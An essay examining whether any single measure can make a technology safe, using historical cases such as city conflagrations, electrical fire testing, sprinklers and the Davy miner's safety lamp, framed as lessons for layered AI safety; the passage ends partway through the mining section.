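# Can a single fix make a technology safe? Lessons from industrial and chemical hazards for advanced AI

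## The claim that safety has no silver bullet

In discussions of safety, a silver bullet is a measure that by itself reduces a danger to an acceptable level and keeps it there. Engineers, regulators and historians of technology mostly use the phrase to say that dangerous technologies have no such fix, and that people become safe through many imperfect measures working at once. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now have to decide whether to wait for one decisive solution or combine many partial ones.

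Jason Crawford, an American writer on the history of technology and the founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, stated the claim forcefully in *No silver bullet*, an essay that The Roots of Progress published on 23 January 2026. He wrote that there is "rarely if ever a silver bullet for risk". His main example is the disappearance of great city fires, which he credits to a long list of inventions, public works, laws and training. He also cites road safety, which came from seat belts, crumple zones, air bags, traffic lights, divided highways, driver licensing, campaigns against drunk driving and other measures. Crawford concludes from these cases that safety requires prevention and "cure", as well as technical measures (products and systems) and social ones (education and law). He expects AI and biotechnology to follow the same pattern and become safe gradually.

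Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), a blog post from a year earlier, also argues, about AI alone, that no single brilliant idea will solve the problem. It says safety will require layered defences and a good deal of infrastructure, both before and after a system goes into use. It argues against the hope that developers could build an AI system good enough at research to find the missing idea for them.

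### Hazard, risk and safeguard

The caustic drain cleaner under a kitchen sink is a hazard, a thing that can cause harm, because it burns skin and eyes. The risk combines how likely such a burn is with how bad it would be. The same bottle poses little risk in a flat of careful adults but much more in a house with a toddler, although the hazard is identical. A safeguard is any device, rule or practice that people use to prevent an accident or limit its harm, such as a child-resistant cap. The poison centre's telephone number on the refrigerator door is also a safeguard, because although it can't prevent an accident, it may greatly reduce the harm if the cap fails.

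### Three claims under one slogan

Someone who says that safety has no silver bullet may mean any of three things, and different evidence would refute each.

The whole-technology claim is that no single measure removes every harm a technology causes. A counterexample would be a technology for which one change removed every harm without introducing new ones. Such a case is hard to imagine. Cars, for example, injure people, pollute the air and make noise, and no single improvement addresses all three. The claim is very probably true but not very informative. It is still useful for answering advertising that says one feature makes a product safe.

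The single-hazard claim, that no one measure removes even one stated hazard, is much bolder, and one good counterexample would refute it. In such a case, the hazard is clear from the start, one measure follows, the harm falls to a level that people accept and stays there for decades, and no other change explains the fall. Counting measures is difficult because a ban also needs inspectors, customs officers, and usually a substitute on the market. A defender of the claim could break any success into a dozen measures, which would make the claim true by definition and historical evidence irrelevant. The fair rule is to count one decision, together with its ordinary enforcement, as one measure.

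The accumulation claim is that safety builds up from many partial measures, none of which would have been enough alone. It describes how safety usually comes about, so one counterexample weakens it without refuting it. Several hazards in which one measure accounts for most of the improvement would refute it. So would several hazards against which people added many safeguards and became no safer.

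Crawford's "rarely if ever" is closest to the accumulation claim, and it allows for exceptions, unlike the title of his essay. His two examples also favor his claim. Fires start from candles, stoves, bad wiring and arson, and cars crash for at least as many reasons, so nobody should expect one measure to deal with either. A harder test would also include hazards with one dominant source.

### The technological fix

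The opposite hope is called the "technological fix", a term coined in 1965 by the physicist Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, according to *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018). *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966) argues that a social problem exists because many people, each acting alone, behave in ways that hurt society, so solving it by persuasion means changing all those minds. A technical project needs far fewer people to agree. If a device can get round the behaviour, nobody has to wait for people to change.

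Weinberg borrowed one example from the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, who argued that safer cars would cut road deaths faster than lessons in careful driving. He also praised the intra-uterine device because it requires one decision from a woman, while the contraceptive pill requires one every day. A more alarming example was the hydrogen bomb, which he thought had made large-scale war irrational without making people good.

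The idea is older than the term. *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018) traces it to Howard Scott, the spokesman of an American movement that wanted engineers to run society. Scott liked to tell how streetcar passengers kept falling from crowded running boards. He said that laws, policing and public education had not helped, and that engineers then solved the problem by building cars without platforms. If the story is accurate, it is a small counterexample to the single-hazard claim, but it is a campaigner's anecdote without injury figures.

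Weinberg, who coined the term "technological fix", did not believe that one fix would usually be enough. He wrote that technological fixes tend to be "incomplete and metastable" (stable only until something disturbs them) and to replace one social problem with another. His main example was the peace that rested on the hydrogen bomb. He proposed to steady it with further partial measures, including civil defence and cheap fresh water from nuclear desalination plants to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. He also granted that technology would never replace social engineering, and thought that its greatest service might be to buy time.

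### Brooks and the arithmetic of partial cures

Much of the slogan's popularity comes from software. Managers in the 1980s wanted something that would make the cost of programs fall as fast as the cost of computers. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) argued that no single development in technology or management was likely to bring even a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years.

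Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, had a structural reason for thinking that no single invention would make software development ten times as productive. He divided the work into an essential part, which is working out a complicated set of interlocking concepts, and an accidental part, such as expressing those concepts in a programming language or waiting for a slow machine. If the accidental part takes up a share *a* of all effort and an invention eliminates it, the remaining effort is 1 − *a*, so productivity rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). For a tenfold gain, *a* must be at least nine tenths. Brooks doubted that so much accidental work was left, since earlier inventions had already removed the largest obstacles. High-level programming languages alone had raised productivity at least fivefold, by most estimates.

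Brooks was writing about labour, but the same arithmetic applies to injuries. A measure that eliminates one cause of death still leaves the deaths from all other causes. If that cause accounts for 30 per cent of deaths, 70 per cent remain, and people will need more measures. If it accounts for 99 per cent, the measure is effectively a silver bullet. This suggests that single fixes should be found where nearly all the harm comes from one source rather than many.

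Brooks nevertheless thought that a disciplined effort to combine many innovations should yield the tenfold gain. "There is no royal road, but there is a road," he wrote. He compared the situation with the germ theory of disease, which ended all hope of magical cures and showed medical workers that progress would come step by step, through constant cleanliness.

Artificial intelligence was one of the candidates Brooks rejected. Forty years later, in March 2026, Crawford reported that some software developers had stopped writing code and left all of it to AI agents. Brooks was writing only about the coming decade, so this does not refute him. But it is a reason to date any claim that no silver bullet exists, because such a claim covers only the measures known at the time, and someone may later invent another.

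### Some measures are better than others

A list of many measures can leave the impression that they are all of a kind. Specialists in workplace safety rank them. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, sets out five levels, with the most effective first. Applied to the drain cleaner, they look like this:

| Level | What people do | The drain cleaner |
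|---|---|---|
| Eliminate | Remove the hazard at its source | Fit a strainer so that the drain stays clear, and keep no cleaner |
| Substitute | Use something safer | Buy an enzyme cleaner |
| Engineer | Keep the hazard away from people | Child-resistant cap, locked cupboard |
| Instruct | Change how people behave | A rule that only adults use it |
| Protect | Put equipment on the person | Gloves and goggles |

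The order reflects how much each level depends on human action. The top three work without much of it, while rules and protective equipment need continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. The CDC notes that elimination and substitution, the two most effective levels, can be the hardest to fit into an existing process, but may be the simplest and cheapest at the design stage. A substitute can also bring its own risks, sometimes only in combination with other substances nearby. For example, an acidic drain cleaner that replaces a caustic one gives off chlorine gas if it mixes with bleach.

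Elimination is the preferred level of the hierarchy of controls because, according to the CDC, "no exposure can occur". Ordinary workplace practice is therefore based on the assumption that a single hazard sometimes has a single fix. Taken literally, the claim that even a single hazard has no silver bullet contradicts that assumption.

### Defence in depth

Engineers often cannot remove a hazard without giving up the technology. A nuclear reactor, for example, needs radioactive fuel. In such cases they rely on defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that people avoid harm even when some of them fail. *Defense in Depth*, a short history by Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, traces the term to the First World War, when the French and German armies dug deep systems of connected trenches so that an enemy who broke through the front line would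 meet another line behind it.

The builders of the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, thought in similar terms. Their "lines of defense" included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, and backup cooling and power. The backup shutdown system had its own backup, a "last ditch" device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators' lives. People in the nuclear field seem to have first used the phrase "defense in depth" in 1958, also at Hanford. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

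Experts disagreed about which part of defense in depth mattered most. Some relied mainly on physical barriers such as containment buildings, while others gave equal weight to the reactor's inherent safety features and to active systems for shutting it down and cooling it. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, found that people have not always used or defined the term consistently. The commission's present definition, in its glossary entry *Defense in depth*, calls for layers that are "independent and redundant", so that operators do not rely exclusively on any single layer, "no matter how robust".

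How much protection several safeguards provide depends on whether they are independent. Five cooling pumps on one power line will all stop if the line goes down. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail for one shared reason. Counting the layers of protection is therefore of little use without knowing what they have in common.

### The Swiss cheese model and its critics

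The British psychologist James Reason developed the best-known model of layered safety, which *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) explains clearly. Each safeguard is a slice of Swiss cheese, and each hole is a weakness in it. Some holes are active errors, such as a nurse picking up the wrong syringe, and others are latent, such as two drugs in similar boxes being stored side by side for years. The holes open and close at random, and harm occurs when they happen to line up, letting the hazard reach the patient. The model has done good in hospitals by shifting attention from the last person to touch the syringe to the conditions that person worked in.

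The main criticism of the model is that it is too simple. Reason's 1990s versions showed causal pathways leading to the weaknesses, but the famous 2000 version omits those pathways. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) groups the model with one from the 1930s that depicts an accident as a row of falling dominoes, and warns that the assumptions in an accident model shape what investigators find. An investigator who assumes that holes open at random may well miss a shared cause, such as a budget cut that opened four of them in the same month.

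Even specialists interpret the Swiss cheese model differently. Perneger questioned 85 people, most of them from health-care policy and quality management, who said they knew the model well. On average, 15.3 of their 23 answers fitted the model, compared with 11.5 expected from guessing. Nearly nine in ten recognized that plugging a hole makes the system safer, but fewer than a third chose adding a slice, even though the model is meant to show the value of several barriers. The respondents were volunteers and probably more interested than most, so general understanding may be worse.

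### Six cases

City fires are Crawford's own example, and the question is whether all of the many measures he describes mattered or whether one or two accounted for most of the gain in safety. The miner's safety lamp was a single device against a single hazard, the naked flame in a gassy mine. Its history is a test of whether such a gain lasts once people respond to it by working in more dangerous places, which researchers call risk compensation. Refrigerant gases are a case of substitution. Over four generations, chemists replaced one gas with another that they had reason to think safer, and each replacement has to be judged by the hazards it brought as well as those it removed.

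The strongest candidates for refuting the claim that no single fix can deal with a hazard are white phosphorus, a match ingredient that destroyed the jaws of factory workers, and the lead compounds in petrol. Governments dealt with both by banning them. Bhopal challenges the claim that safety comes from accumulating safeguards. The pesticide plant in that Indian city had several, yet in December 1984 a toxic gas escaped and killed thousands of people. A sister plant at Institute, West Virginia, handled the same chemical and eventually gave it up. Engineers call removing or shrinking a hazard, instead of adding equipment to contain it, inherently safer design. The question at Institute is whether the change eliminated the danger or moved it elsewhere.

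## How cities stopped burning down

For most of history, people in towns lived with the danger of conflagrations, fires that spread from building to building until they destroyed a large part of a town. In *Large Fires and Climatic Variability in Urban Europe, 1500–1800*, the historian David Garrioch found records of 574 peacetime fires that each burned at least 100 houses, though his survey leaves out Russia and much of eastern Europe. The largest, the Great Fire of London in 1666, destroyed about 13,200 houses. Such fires continued in Europe until the 1840s and in the United States until the early twentieth century, and then nearly stopped.

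Whether one burning house turns into a burning city depends on how easily fire passes between buildings. Suppose that each burning building sets fire to *R* others, on average, before it burns out or someone puts it out. If *R* is 1.5, a single fire ignites about 58 buildings in the tenth round of spreading. If *R* is 0.8, the fire dies out after five buildings on average, because 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5. Real streets are less regular, and a strong wind can raise *R* within minutes. Still, a city can prevent conflagrations without making every building fireproof if it keeps *R* below 1.

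### One fire, stage by stage

On a Sunday morning in February 1904, an ember or spark lit packing cases in the basement of Baltimore's Hurst building, a six-storey business headquarters that was supposed to be fireproof. The fire burned for more than 30 hours and destroyed over 1,500 buildings (Rhodes, 2015, *Conflagration in Baltimore*).

Preventing ignition means having fewer flames. Before electric light and heat, people lit their rooms with candles, oil and gas. They often kept a fire going all night because, as The Roots of Progress points out, fires were hard to start before matches.

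Next, the fire grows inside the building. In the Hurst building, hot air rushed up an open lift shaft and staircase, and an explosion then blew off the roof and showered the neighbouring buildings with burning debris. Noncombustible floors, enclosed stairs and automatic sprinklers slow a fire at this stage. Some factories already had them. *The Fireproof Building* (McSwain, 2000), a review of a book by the historian Sara Wermiel, notes that the factories' mutual insurers required sprinklers and stairways separated from the work floors.

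Firefighters arrived quickly in Baltimore, so detection was not the problem there. In earlier centuries, a watchman had to spot the fire and then run, shout or ring a bell. The telegraph and telephone made the alarm faster, and automatic detectors could later raise it without a witness.

Firefighters who came by train from Washington found that their hoses did not fit Baltimore's hydrants, and the adapters they improvised severely limited the water pressure. Demolition crews tried to clear firebreaks with explosives, but the blasts failed to bring the buildings down and broke windows next door, which made the neighboring buildings easier to ignite. Firefighters need powerful pumps, standard fittings, training, and hydrants on a water supply that can meet a sudden large demand. Training had by then become a city service. *The Development of Municipal Fire Departments in the United States*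 (1979) reports that no American city paid its firemen in 1852, but by 1880 most cities with more than 10,000 people did.

Masonry walls, gaps between buildings, and codes that require both limit how far a fire spreads. In Baltimore, wind gusting above 30 miles an hour drove the fire across 86 blocks before firefighters stopped it at a canal about 75 feet wide. The fire insurers' national board issued guidelines for building codes the next year, and cities were more willing to adopt them after the fires in Baltimore and, in 1906, San Francisco.

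The last stage is escape, which depends on exits. Only four or five people died in Baltimore, where the fire started in a business district on a Sunday.

### Electric light brought fires of its own

In May 1881 Thomas Edison assured New York's fire insurers that his lighting system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". By the end of that year at least 23 electrical fires had broken out in New England, according to the textbook *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*. The insurers wrote the first American wiring standard that year. One of its five rules required wires that could carry 50 per cent more current than the lamps and machines on them would draw. In a January 1882 bulletin, the Edison Electric Light Co blamed the insurers' distrust on fires from arc lights, a rival technology.

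The buildings at the Chicago world's fair of 1893 had miles of new wiring close to facades of jute and plaster. Insurers considered refusing to cover them, according to Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016). They sent for William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer who inspected wiring for insurers in Boston. Merrill had already proposed that his employer test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but his employer had declined. In Chicago he inspected the exhibits and alarm systems, and the insurers then insured the buildings, at least partly because of his work.

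After the fair, manufacturers asked Merrill how to confirm that their products were safe. He used money from insurers and some of those manufacturers to start the bureau that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). UL dates its founding to 1894. Its first laboratory was a room above the stables of a fire patrol station, where Merrill and three assistants tested arc lamps, sockets, switches and wires. UL's label became a valued mark of quality. Crawford reports that arson now causes more fires in the United States than either electronics or appliances.

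Nobody seems to have measured how much of that improvement came from testing. The histories of UL come mainly from UL, and they differ even about the fair. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* says that it ran without a major electrical fire, while *Engineering Progress* says that smaller ones persisted. The insurers had good reason to want honest tests, though, since they paid for the fires. Merrill had dealt with the fair's wiring but not its jute and plaster, and in July 1894 a fire destroyed the abandoned fairground.

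### How much of the work did brick do?

Crawford lists the measures but doesn't estimate how much each one contributed. Economic historians have tried to, and the best evidence comes from England. Jones, Porter and Turner counted more than 500 fires between 1500 and 1800 that burned ten or more houses in a provincial town. Ewen's *The Problem of Fire in Nineteenth Century British Cities* reports that they found 99 such fires in the nineteenth century, only about 17 of them after 1850. The number began to fall steeply after 1760, while towns were growing fast.

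The economic historians Frost and Jones (1989) called this divergence the "fire gap". They attributed it to less flammable building materials and larger house plots, both of which they thought owed more to rising incomes than to town planning. Jones (2020) again calls brick and tile the main advance, especially tile roofs in place of thatch, and adds that safety measures such as hand pumps had barely coped with big fires. The dates support this view. The English decline was well under way before anyone had telegraph alarms, automatic sprinklers or electric light, so none of them can have started it.

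The United States, where timber was cheap, offers a rough comparison. In the 1850s it had at least 1.5 fires a month that destroyed 20 or more buildings or did at least $200,000 of damage, according to the historian Daniel Immerwahr, quoted in the Kent Clark Center's *Disasters & Insurance*. Provincial England, with a similar population, had a fire that destroyed 20 or more buildings once every two or three years, less than a thirtieth as often. The American count includes some fires that were costly rather than large, and the English one omits London, but these differences are unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Immerwahr's article *Capitalism and Fire in the Nineteenth-Century United States* puts the American cost of fires per head around 1900 at eight times the European figure.

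Better firefighting was not enough to stop cities from burning down. Most sizeable American cities had paid fire brigades by 1880, yet Seattle burned in 1889, Jacksonville in 1901 and Baltimore in 1904. San Francisco lost about 28,000 buildings in the fires that followed the 1906 earthquake.

Other historians think the brick explanation is too simple. *Towards a fire history of European cities* (2018) argues that the danger also depended on everyday use of flame, weather, trade and government responses. Garrioch's figures show little sign of an early fire gap outside England. He found 241 large fires in the seventeenth century and 228 in the eighteenth, although there were more and bigger towns by then. He also found that the largest fires came overwhelmingly in hot, dry and windy weather. London had gone six weeks without rain before the fire of 1666. The English database is also incomplete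 and misses at least one great fire in Liverpool.

Brick also works poorly when only a few owners use it. Engineers who studied the ruins of Baltimore found that the structures of its fireproof buildings had mostly survived while their contents burned. Wermiel concluded that such buildings could help prevent a conflagration, but not as "islands in a sea of firetraps". One brick building in a wooden street hardly changes the average *R*. The benefit appears when most neighbours have built in brick too, and an owner who pays for brick gets only part of it.

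After the great fire of 1871 and a smaller one in 1874, insurers pressed Chicago into banning nearly all new wooden buildings. In Boston, which burned in 1872, property developers blocked a similar rule. *Natural Disasters, Industrial Policy, and Innovation* (Coluccia and Squicciarini, 2025) compares each city with a statistical composite of cities that had not burned. Ten years after its fire, Chicago had about twice as many construction patents as its composite, with the gains concentrated in materials other than wood. Boston showed no such effect. The study measured patents and manufacturing but not fires, so it does not show that the ban made Chicago safer. Chicago also moved lumber yards out of built-up areas and re-equipped its fire department at about the same time, so the ban's effect on safety would be hard to isolate.

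Elsewhere the pressure to build safely came from insurance prices. Rhodes explains that in 1904 premiums seldom rewarded safer construction, because insurers could cover their losses by raising everyone's rates. The San Francisco fires then wiped out all the underwriting profit American insurers had made since 1860, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and states resisted further rate increases. After a New York legislative inquiry in 1910, insurers increasingly tied premiums to each building's features and offered whole cities lower rates for adopting codes.

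Conflagrations in American cities became very rare after Atlanta burned in 1917. In 1914, a fire had destroyed about a third of Salem, Massachusetts, according to *The Conflagration at Salem, Mass*, Smith's report to the insurers of a large mill there. One historian whom Rhodes quotes calls Baltimore "the last of its kind", which is a little early.

Noncombustible construction probably explains most of the decline in fires spreading through cities in England, and a large share of it in America. This weakens the claim that safety builds up from many measures of similar importance. But it is not a clear case of a single fix either. No single decision caused the change in construction in England, and in America the change required codes, inspectors and insurers, while fire brigades and alarms improved over the same decades.

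### Deaths inside fireproof buildings

Brick did much less for people inside a burning building. The Iroquois Theatre in Chicago had fireproof floors, roofs and partitions when it burned in 1903, and 581 people died. McSwain lists steps in front of the doors, inadequate balcony stairs, fire escapes exposed to the flames and a lack of exit signs. In 1911 the Triangle Shirtwaist fire in New York killed 146 garment workers. Their building, made of iron, steel and tile, survived in good condition, but several doors opened inwards and one may have been locked. Each city rewrote its rules on exits after its fire.

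In Britain, conflagrations declined while fires in single buildings and the casualties from them rose, so counting only conflagrations would miss much of the problem. Ewen calculates that reported fires in Glasgow increased from about 7 a year per 10,000 people in 1855–65 to nearly 10 in 1895–1905. Many of these fires were minor, and some of the increase may have occurred because people became more willing to call the fire brigade.

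American fire deaths fell from 28.6 per million people in 1980 to about 11 in 2023, according to the International Fire and Safety Journal's *City fires cut in half through decades of improved safety measures*, which summarizes an analysis by the journalist Bryan Walsh. Walsh credits steady regulation and small innovations rather than a breakthrough. Fires still killed about 3,800 civilians in 2022, according to National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) figures cited in Conversable Economist's *Some facts about fires* (2024).

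The number of reported fires also fell by about half after 1980, while the population grew by nearly half. Together these figures imply that a reported fire is about as likely to kill someone now as then, and that most of the gain came from having fewer fires. This is uncertain because people warned early by smoke alarms may put out small fires themselves and never report them. Although the overall death rate per fire is about the same, TheBigRedGuide notes that deaths per 1,000 fires have fallen in apartment buildings but risen in one- and two-family homes, which are less regulated.

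### What the sprinkler figures can show

Sprinklers come closest to a single fix for fire, because they detect a fire and put water on it without human help. NFPA Journal (2022) reports that from 2015 to 2019 they operated in 92 per cent of the fires large enough to activate them, and controlled 96 per cent of the fires in which they operated. Together, these figures give a success rate of about 88 per cent. One sprinkler head was enough in 77 per cent of the fires where any operated.

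The effect on deaths looks just as large. NFPA (2017) found 87 per cent fewer deaths per 1,000 reported fires in properties with sprinklers than in those with no automatic extinguishing system, though injuries were only 27 per cent lower. Xplorlabs' *Fire Sprinkler Use and Efficiency* (2024) puts the reduction in deaths at 90 per cent for 2017 to 2021. But these figures compare different kinds of buildings. Sprinklers are common in hotels, hospitals and newer blocks, which usually also have alarms, staff and good exits, while only about 5 per cent of American homes have sprinklers. Installing them in every house might not cut deaths by 87 per cent.

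The reliability figures also depend on judgement, because someone has to decide whether each fire was large enough to set off the system. Older figures have a further weakness because, according to Fire Engineering's *Sprinklers*, the national reporting form changed in 1999 and not every fire department switched to the new one.

### Los Angeles, January 2025

Conflagrations have returned to the United States, mostly where houses stand beside or among flammable vegetation. The 2018 Camp Fire in northern California killed 85 people and destroyed more than 18,000 structures (USC Dornsife, *Malibu Burning*), more than Chicago lost in its 1871 fire.

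In January 2025, fires in and around Los Angeles killed 32 people, according to the International Fire and Safety Journal's *Southern California Fires findings raise hard questions on urban preparedness*. The two worst, the Palisades and Eaton fires, together destroyed more than 15,000 structures. California's governor commissioned two studies from the Fire Safety Research Institute, which is part of the organization that grew out of Merrill's laboratory. The first, *Southern California Fires Timeline Report*, reconstructs how both fires spread from the morning of 7 January to the next morning. It calls them "major conflagrations", the old term for city fires, but does not explain why particular houses burned.

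The main change was how fire reached the houses. Alarms, sprinklers and fire engines work best against a fire that starts in one room of one building. A wind-driven wildfire can drop embers on hundreds of roofs and gardens at once, and indoor sprinklers cannot put out a burning roof. According to FireRescue1's *FSRI timeline*, twelve fires burned at the same time across Los Angeles and Ventura counties, so the brigades could not concentrate on one. Aircraft could not fly. Los Angeles County (2026), summarizing an investigation into the Eaton fire, says commanders had no aerial view to track its spread in real time.

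Warnings did not save everyone in the Eaton fire. All but one of the 19 people who died were west of Lake Avenue, according to LAist, and residents there had questioned the timing of the alerts. Investigators hired by the county fire department found no misconduct or delay in the decisions to evacuate that area. They concluded that officials gave the orders before the fire crossed the avenue, shortly before 5:15 in the morning, as KFI AM 640's *Eaton Fire Report Clears Officials of Evacuation Delay* (2026) reports. These findings call for some caution because the department commissioned the review of its own work, although reviews by other firms reached similar conclusions.

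In May 2026 the cause of the Eaton fire was still undetermined. The US Department of Justice has sued the utility Southern California Edison, alleging that one of its power lines started the fire. Power lines also caused the Camp Fire. Product testing had made electricity much safer indoors, but it does not cover power lines on windy hillsides.

Wind had long helped fires spread through cities. In 1666 it carried embers several hundred metres ahead of the flames in London, and in 1723 a fire in Stockholm crossed nearly a kilometre of harbour. American cities also had not rebuilt in brick as thoroughly as Crawford's essay suggests, since most of the country's houses still have timber frames.

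Roofs may matter more than fire engines in modern wildfires too. After a wildfire reached San Bernardino, California, in 1980, a captain in the city's fire department said that even 500 fire engines along the hillside could not have stopped it. According to the radio programme 99% Invisible, a researcher noticed that houses with wooden roofs had burned, while most houses in a development across the street with no wooden roofs had survived. One street is weak evidence, but it is consistent with what Jones found about thatch and tile in England.

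## The miner's safety lamp and the risks it made possible

Coal seams give off methane, which miners called firedamp. The gas has no colour or smell, and it explodes on contact with a flame when it makes up roughly 5 to 15 per cent of the air. At the start of the nineteenth century, miners worked mostly by candlelight. In the gassiest places they used a steel mill, a small wheel that one worker turned against a flint to make sparks. It gave a feeble light, tired workers so quickly that they had to take turns, and could still ignite the gas. Major accidents alone killed 558 people in Northumberland and Durham between 1786 and 1815, according to a figure quoted by the Pitt Rivers Museum.

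On 25 May 1812 an explosion at Felling colliery, near Gateshead in north-east England, killed 92 men and boys. The disaster led to the founding of a society at Sunderland the next year to prevent such accidents, as James (2015) recounts in *Safety Underground*, a lecture on the history of the lamp. In its first report, the society said that only "scientific men" could supply a cheap and effective remedy.

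The report included a letter from John Buddle, the region's leading mining engineer, who ventilated his gassy pits with at most about 7,000 cubic feet of air a minute. Buddle thought that further mechanical improvements would not prevent explosions, according to *Coal Mines Inspection*, an 1879 history of the British mining laws. He hoped instead for a single fix from chemists, a way to make the gas harmless. By 1829 he considered 18,000 cubic feet a minute necessary in one of his pits, so there had been more to gain from ventilation than he had thought.

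### How wire gauze stops a flame

The society turned to Humphry Davy, a chemist at the Royal Institution in London. In October 1815 he and his assistant, Michael Faraday, began working intensively on the problem. Davy wanted a lamp that let out light but not enough heat to ignite the gas outside. His first lamps had very narrow glass tubes for a chimney. By the end of December he had found that a cylinder of wire gauze around the flame did the same job more simply.

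Air and firedamp pass through the lamp's gauze and burn inside it. To cause an explosion, the flame would have to travel back out through the holes. The metal wires conduct heat away so quickly that the burning gas cools below its ignition temperature as it enters a hole, and the flame stops there. Miners could also use the lamp to detect firedamp, because the gas made the flame longer and bluer.

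Davy's gauze lamps passed their first underground test at Hebburn colliery on 9 January 1816. George Stephenson, a colliery engineer later famous for his railways, had developed his own safety lamp in the same months, almost certainly independently. Davy did not patent his invention, and the simplest version cost only five or six shillings. Davy's lamp soon replaced the steel mill.

The lamp used a thin layer of wire to keep the flame away from the gas but did not remove the gas, so a miner's life depended on that wire.

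### Where the lamp failed

Davy designed his lamp for still air. A strong enough air current could push the flame through the gauze or blow it out. The economic historians Murray and Silvestre explain in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900* that a miner whose light went out might have to walk as far as three miles to a lamp shop. The alternative was to relight the lamp on the spot, where there might be gas.

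Ventilation was the other main protection against firedamp, but the faster air currents that removed more gas also made the older lamps less safe. A royal commission on mine accidents, which sat from 1879 to 1886, tested more than 250 lamps. Many types failed in explosive air moving faster than 1,000 feet a minute, about 11 miles an hour, according to the Science Museum Group's *Safety lamp*. The commission warned that the older Davy and Stephenson types were unsafe in the faster currents unless they had a tall shield. Many mines still used them. In 1868, half a century after their invention, variants of those two designs made up nine tenths of the safety lamps in Britain.

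The gauze was also fragile. One broken or rusted wire could leave a hole large enough for a flame to pass through. Dirt clogged the mesh, and in some lamps the wire became red hot and could no longer cool the gas. Scientific American's *English Mine Explosions* reported in 1853 that miners in one pit treated a single safety lamp as a kind of charm against firedamp and kept burning candles around it. The magazine took its account from a British journal and mostly blamed the miners' ignorance and carelessness.

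But miners had a good reason to prefer candles, because the lamp's gauze blocked much of the light. Reporters who went down several mines in 1866 were "painfully struck" by how poor the light was, according to The Engineer's *May 1866 lighting the way for mine safety*. They had no figures, but they suspected that bad light indirectly caused many deaths. The suspicion is reasonable, since Buddle had written in 1813 that ordinary accidents did more harm in his district than explosions, and a miner who can barely see the roof is less likely to notice that it is about to fall.

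### What Buddle told the House of Lords

In 1829 a House of Lords committee on the coal trade asked Buddle whether Davy's lamp had reduced accidents from explosions. He believed that it had, but he said the average loss of life had been "nearly about the same" over the past 34 years, with the lamp in use for less than half of them. The transcript, *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee*, records his explanation that owners with the lamp were now working much more dangerous mines, which they "could not have possibly worked without it". Some were reopened old collieries that were producing the best coal.

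Buddle accepted that the lamp gave protection, but said owners had used that protection to reach more coal instead of making the existing mines safer. Later writers sometimes overstated his evidence. *Coal Mines Inspection*, for example, has him reporting a "greater" loss of life after the lamp, but he does not say this in the transcript. Buddle was also an interested witness, since he managed collieries for a living, and he gave the committee no death figures to support his average.

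### Checking the counts of 1835

Six years later, a House of Commons committee counted 447 deaths in the 18 years before the lamp and 538 in the 18 years after, an increase of 20 per cent. These figures are too weak to show that the lamp made mining more dangerous, though people have cited them as evidence that it did.

The two periods differ by 91 deaths, one fewer than the explosion at Felling caused. If that explosion had happened a few years later, the comparison would have been quite different. While the committee was sitting, another explosion, at Wallsend, killed 102 men and boys in a seam that miners could work only with safety lamps.

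The records were also poor. The committee admitted that it "failed in obtaining accurate information", and many counties sent it no returns. Coroners rarely held inquests on dead miners until the Sunderland society began to press for them around 1814. Deaths before the lamp are therefore more likely to be missing from the records than deaths after it, which would make the lamp look worse than it was.

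The committee's figures are also inconsistent. It separately estimated 954 deaths for the 25 years before 1835. If that estimate covered the same mines and kinds of accident, subtracting the 538 deaths after the lamp leaves 416 for the last six or seven years before it. That would leave only 31 of the 447 deaths before the lamp for the preceding eleven years or so. But two explosions in 1805 alone killed 73 people. Either the two counts covered different things or at least one is badly wrong.

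### Why a rate is better than a total

Even accurate death totals would not show whether mining had become safer, because they don't account for the number of miners. If a coalfield grows from 10,000 miners to 20,000 over a generation and still has 40 deaths a year, each miner's risk of death has halved.

The same reasoning applies to the 1835 count. Deaths rose by 20 per cent between the two periods, but coal output almost certainly grew by more, which would mean that deaths per ton fell. British output was about 10 million tons in 1800, 15 million in 1816 and 50 million in 1850. More directly, James reports that deaths per million tons in the north-eastern coalfield rose steeply until 1815, fell just as steeply afterwards, and then declined gradually, except in 1844, when an explosion at Haswell colliery killed 95 people.

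Deaths per worker measure how dangerous mining is, so they are a better test of a safety device than deaths per ton of coal, which can fall simply because each miner digs more. But systematic national figures for Britain start only in the 1850s.

Neither rate isolates the effect of the lamp. Buddle more than doubled the ventilation in at least one of his pits in these years, which would have prevented some explosions even without the lamp. But owners were also opening gassier seams, so the lamp probably protected a miner in any given pit better than the average rate suggests.

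### What lowered the death rate after 1850

Murray and Silvestre report death rates per worker for five countries in the second half of the century. They took the rates from official statistics collected by Carroll Wright, an American labour statistician.

| Country | Period | Deaths per 10,000 workers, first year | Deaths per 10,000 workers, last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 1854–1903 | 41.7 | 12.0 |
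| France | 1853–1901 | 38.7 | 10.2 |
| Austria | 1875–1903 | 35.1 | 7.7 |
| Belgium | 1851–1902 | 21.8 | 10.7 |
| Prussia | 1852–1903 | 16.4 | 19.2 |

One large explosion can distort a single year's figure, but the decline was clear everywhere except Prussia, where the rate rose by two thirds up to 1870 and began to fall only in the mid-1880s. In France, the total again hid an improvement. Accidents killed 169 French miners in 1885 and about as many at the turn of the century, but by then there were two thirds more miners. Deaths in firedamp explosions had fallen by three quarters.

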